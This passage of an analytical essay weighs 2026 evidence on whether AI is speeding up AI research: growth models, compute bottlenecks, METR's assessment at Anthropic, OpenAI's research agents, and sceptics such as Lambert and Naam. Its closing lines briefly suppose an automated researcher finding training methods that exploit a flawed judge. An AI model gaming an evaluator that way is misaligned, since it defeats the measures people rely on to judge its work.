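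In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho applied this approach to several kinds of software. They estimated $r$ at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good development records, and about 1.4 for computer vision, with a wide margin of error.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used evidence of this kind to argue that returns could well be high enough for progress to accelerate. In a follow-up for Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated $r$ at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They gave about a 60% chance that fully automated AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

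At the low end of that range, 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, so progress soon becomes very slow. At the high end, 3.6, each doubling takes about 40% less time than the last. The central estimate is close enough to 1 that a small error in measuring research input would change the forecast from acceleration to slowdown.

Some newer evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In July 2026, METR estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work. The effort per contribution seemed to have stayed about the same since early 2025, though the researchers had expected it to rise. If each 1% improvement really takes the same effort regardless of how much work came before, returns are better than the formula allows for any fixed $r$. But two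 interviews and a language model's estimates of effort are weak evidence, and the contest's models are tiny compared with commercial ones.

### Experiments need chips

So far, the model covers only the thinking involved in research. Somebody also has to test each new method, and a large company's AI researchers could easily have more ideas than its chips could test. When METR set AI agents to work on the NanoGPT contest, experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, although METR thinks its agents used chips wastefully.

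Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, name such compute bottlenecks as one thing that could dampen an acceleration. (The other is the trouble of fitting AI into a company's existing work.) The objection is easy to add to the model. Suppose that labour and experiments matter equally, so that yearly research input is the square root of labour times the computing power for experiments. If the number of chips is fixed, twice as many AI researchers then produce only 1.41 times as much research. Each doubling of efficiency takes

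$$2^{1/r - 1/2}$$

times as long as the last, which is less than 1 only if $r$ is above 2. With $r = 1.2$, each doubling now takes 26% longer than the one before. An estimate of $r$ is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear whether it already allows for scarce chips.

The first of two good replies is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If researchers need half as many chips to train a model of a given quality, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the threshold for $r$ returns to 1. This reply holds only if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. If they have to test a method on a model nearly as large as the next flagship, experiments grow along with the models and the saving disappears.

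Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data on four AI companies to test whether researchers can make up for a lack of chips. In their basic model, researchers largely could, but not in a version that accounted for the growing size of the best models.

The other reply is that a better researcher wastes fewer experiments. As in the earlier example, ruling out half the possible explanations with each experiment is much quicker than ruling out a tenth. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. A system that can skip the worse idea can use its chips for other experiments, which is in effect like having more chips.

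Neither reply shows that chips won't be a bottleneck, but together they make it doubtful that a fixed supply of chips would stop progress soon. Companies also keep adding chips, so the supply isn't fixed.

### An acceleration that people caused

Knowing how earlier accelerations in AI progress happened helps in judging whether AI has sped up AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for acceleration in four measures of progress: a general index of benchmarks, METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

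The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and checked how well each curve predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a definite date, as the growth model does when $r$ is above 1.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fitted them best, one for reasoning models and one, a half to a third as steep, for all others. This looks like a one-time speed-up rather than progress that feeds on itself. It came with reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which human researchers introduced. However, several upward-bending curves fitted individual measures nearly as well, so the test can't rule out continuing acceleration.

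WeirdML showed no acceleration. Its models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no other tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The benchmark also had only a year of data from before reasoning models, so any acceleration would have been hard to detect.

This supports half of the reply to saturation, since a new method did take over when the gains from an old one were shrinking. But the study ends before the models of late 2026, and it doesn't show whether a model could have found the new method.

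### What METR found at Anthropic

The most important evidence so far comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

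The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch AI index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on that version have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI help, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Taken at face value, these numbers imply that Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, and would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution to the speed-up.

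The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Bot Mutiny gives two explanations that METR considers for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

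Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and said that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% is therefore a judgement that others can't reproduce, though the people who made it have seen more than anyone else outside the company.

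There are still good reasons to take it seriously. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work, though Eryk Salvaggio, a critic discussed below, calls the report commissioned. The result also surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has studied the question closely, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. OpenAI's falling pretraining loss in 2026 is similar evidence from another company, though part of that fall probably comes from a backlog of older improvements.

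Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that the company has already crossed that threshold.

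### How much faster the researchers must be

A doubling of overall progress requires far more than a doubling of researchers' speed. Cotra works through the reasons.

Progress comes from better methods and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute half. If growth in compute stays the same and total progress doubles, better methods must arrive three times as fast, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If methods used to contribute two thirds, they must arrive 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

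Methods in turn depend on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and AI speeds up only the labour, a two- to threefold increase in new methods requires AI to make researchers four to nine times as productive. Cotra guesses that the current figure is about ten, because the easiest ideas have been used up faster than they used to be. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about 12.

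Squaring makes this result very sensitive to the starting figure. If half of progress comes from methods, METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 corresponds to a 1.4-fold to 23-fold increase in labour, even assuming AI caused the entire acceleration. The staff's own figure doesn't narrow this range much. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that software engineers in an earlier METR study greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

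When Anthropic presented its Mythos model, the company's researchers reported that it made them four times as productive. Greenblatt estimated 1.6 times. Todd, writing shortly after the presentation, calculated that a 1.6-fold increase in productivity would speed up progress only about 1.2-fold, because research also needs compute.

Another clue is that Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies researchers are more than twice as productive, if the code is as good as before and no wordier. Others at METR disagree. Models tend to write more code than a task needs, so the assumption about wordiness is questionable.

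None of this shows that progress will keep accelerating. Suppose yearly research input normally grows by half each year, and AI then doubles it once. Progress in methods is at first twice as fast as normal. But the extra research uses up ideas sooner, so progress falls to 1.5 times its normal rate after a year and about 1.3 times after two. AI's contribution has to keep growing for progress to stay at double its normal rate, and has to grow faster still for progress to accelerate further.

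A year of progress at 1.9 times the old pace therefore suggests that AI's contribution grew during the year. We would need to know $r$ to predict whether it will grow enough in 2027, and we can't estimate $r$ from one change of pace. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In the growth model, this requires either high returns or a chip supply that grows quickly enough to make up for low returns.

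### Research tasks at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. In November, OpenAI published a second report under the same main title, which tracked how often agents finished the work that researchers gave them.

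In October, agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) presents this as a sign that AI development could speed up. Success varied a lot by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

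An agent that succeeds less than half the time can still save time if people can quickly tell whether its work is good. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes, and the researcher does the task by hand if the agent fails. The researcher's average time falls from three hours to about two hours and 35 minutes with a 25% success rate, just under two hours with 46%, and about 58 minutes with 79%. If checking took two hours, delegating the task would waste time at 25% and 46%.

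The 46% covers only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and people presumably keep the work they expect agents to get wrong. It therefore doesn't measure the share of AI research that agents can do. The rise from 23% may also understate the improvement, because researchers probably delegate harder tasks as agents get better. According to The Rundown AI, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours in OpenAI's September figures needed human intervention, and the success charts left out uncertain outcomes.

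Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August. OpenAI's supply of chips had grown too, so it's hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents. The company warns that overall progress probably won't speed up as much as these measures of activity, because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### Friction and weak feedback

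Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, accepts that models now help to build their successors but doubts that this leads to a takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay published in Interconnects earlier in 2026, he expects three kinds of friction to make progress look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

The research that models can automate is too narrow to produce a leading model. An agent can reduce one number, such as the loss on a test set, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once, and the best researchers stand out by making many ideas work together. Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. Lambert points out that one researcher can benefit a lot from three or four agents, but few people could use 30 or 40 well, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to propose the same solutions.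 Company leaders decide who gets the chips, and they are unlikely to let agents alone control billions of dollars' worth.

Lambert illustrates the second point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If agents make a share $p$ of the work $s$ times as fast, the whole project becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

times as fast. If they make three quarters of the work ten times as fast, the project speeds up 3.1 times. Even if that three quarters took no time at all, the project could be only four times as fast. This is the same problem as the project with one step that still takes people a year.

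The November data support Lambert's point that automation is uneven, since a range from 25% to 79% leaves plenty of slow steps. They are harder to reconcile with strong friction. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this. METR's estimate is evidence against linear progress at a single rate over the whole period, but not against linear progress at a faster rate since October 2025. The data have no bearing on the company politics that decide who gets chips.

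Naam (2026) makes a more quantitative case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, concluding that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, but does not expect a sudden explosion soon. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

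In a simplified version of the loop, which is not Naam's own calculation, each improvement makes research better and so leads to a further improvement $f$ times as large. The total is then $1/(1-f)$ times the original improvement, and the loop sustains itself if $f$ reaches 1. If the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, $f$ is between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback adds only 11% to 25% to the progress that people and new chips would bring anyway.

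METR's main estimate suggests a stronger loop. If AI raised the speed from about 1.2 to 1.9, it added roughly 60%, which corresponds to an $f$ of almost 0.4. The loop would still need to be about two and a half times stronger to sustain itself. But at the bottom of METR's range, where progress is only 1.1 times as fast as before, AI added about 8%, and Naam's estimate would be about right or even too high. The comparison also assumes a steady speed-up. If agents became useful all at once in 2026, some of the gain is temporary and $f$ is lower, but $f$ will rise if they are still improving quickly.

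Naam's claim in a September essay that there were no signs of runaway acceleration has held up poorly. The acceleration still doesn't seem to be runaway, but METR's report, published less than six weeks later, gave good evidence that progress had sped up. His claim that better AI may be needed just to maintain the pace of progress has held up much better. Cotra relies on the same effect to argue that AI's contribution must already be large.

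Neither sceptic gives much reason to reject the weaker conclusion about nearly all cognitive tasks. The blogger Noah Smith writes in an introduction to Naam's essay that he is agnostic about an explosion but expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most or all respects soon, with or without one.

### Whose self-improvement is it?

Salvaggio (2026) asks in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. Claude had written 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026, but people chose what to build, other companies made the chips, customers and investors paid for them, and some of the training data came from outside.

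What happened at Anthropic in 2026 was not strictly self-improvement if the "self" is the model. It was if the "self" is the whole company, but companies have been improving themselves for centuries, so the term would not describe anything new. It seems more useful to ask which inputs grow automatically when the model gets better. More efficient software immediately allows a company to run more AI researchers on the same chips. It doesn't immediately produce more people with good judgement or more chips, since factories and power stations take years to build. The growth model describes a loop that contains only software, so it applies to Anthropic only to the extent that software can substitute for those other inputs.

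Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to computing instead of staff. If a company could move half its researchers to other work without slowing its research, that would be much better evidence of a self-sufficient loop than any amount of code written by models.

Salvaggio worries most about a lack of variety. Agents that are copies of one model share its blind spots, so a loop without enough outside input may keep returning to the same ideas, as R-Zero's questions did when a model chose its own practice problems. The essay describes a study from the summer of 2026 that looked for this kind of failure in research. AI agents received the research questions behind unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents designed and ran their own experiments,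 and the human researchers graded the results.

The agents handled the engineering, but they were bad at choosing hypotheses and deciding what evidence would answer the question, and they carried on with approaches that had clearly failed. This is a better test of independent research than a benchmark with a fixed score. But models have improved since the summer, and although agents would need these skills to do research alone, they can speed it up without them as long as people choose the questions and abandon the dead ends.

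### From measurable tasks to every task

Nearly all the evidence of acceleration comes from tasks with clear answers. METR limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks, and Lorica points out that it's unclear how far the findings apply to messier work. Epoch AI gives the same warning about the three measures that showed acceleration, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Even if the pace of progress doubled again in 2027, P5 would still need separate support.

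Faster research could provide some of that support indirectly. An automated researcher could look for ways to train models on tasks that no program can check, and it might find methods like J-Zero's improving judge. Cheaper models and better tools would also make it easier to run the slow experiments that some subjects require. If $r$ is above 1, even a weak connection between progress on measurable tasks and progress on the rest might be enough.

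However, research on training methods also has a task ceiling. Researchers can compare two ways of training a model to do mathematics by counting the proofs it produces, but if the task is writing novels, somebody has to judge the novels. Lambert observes that models' writing has tended to level off because readers want conflicting things. If the judge has a weakness, an automated researcher that works ten times as fast will only find the methods that exploit it sooner.
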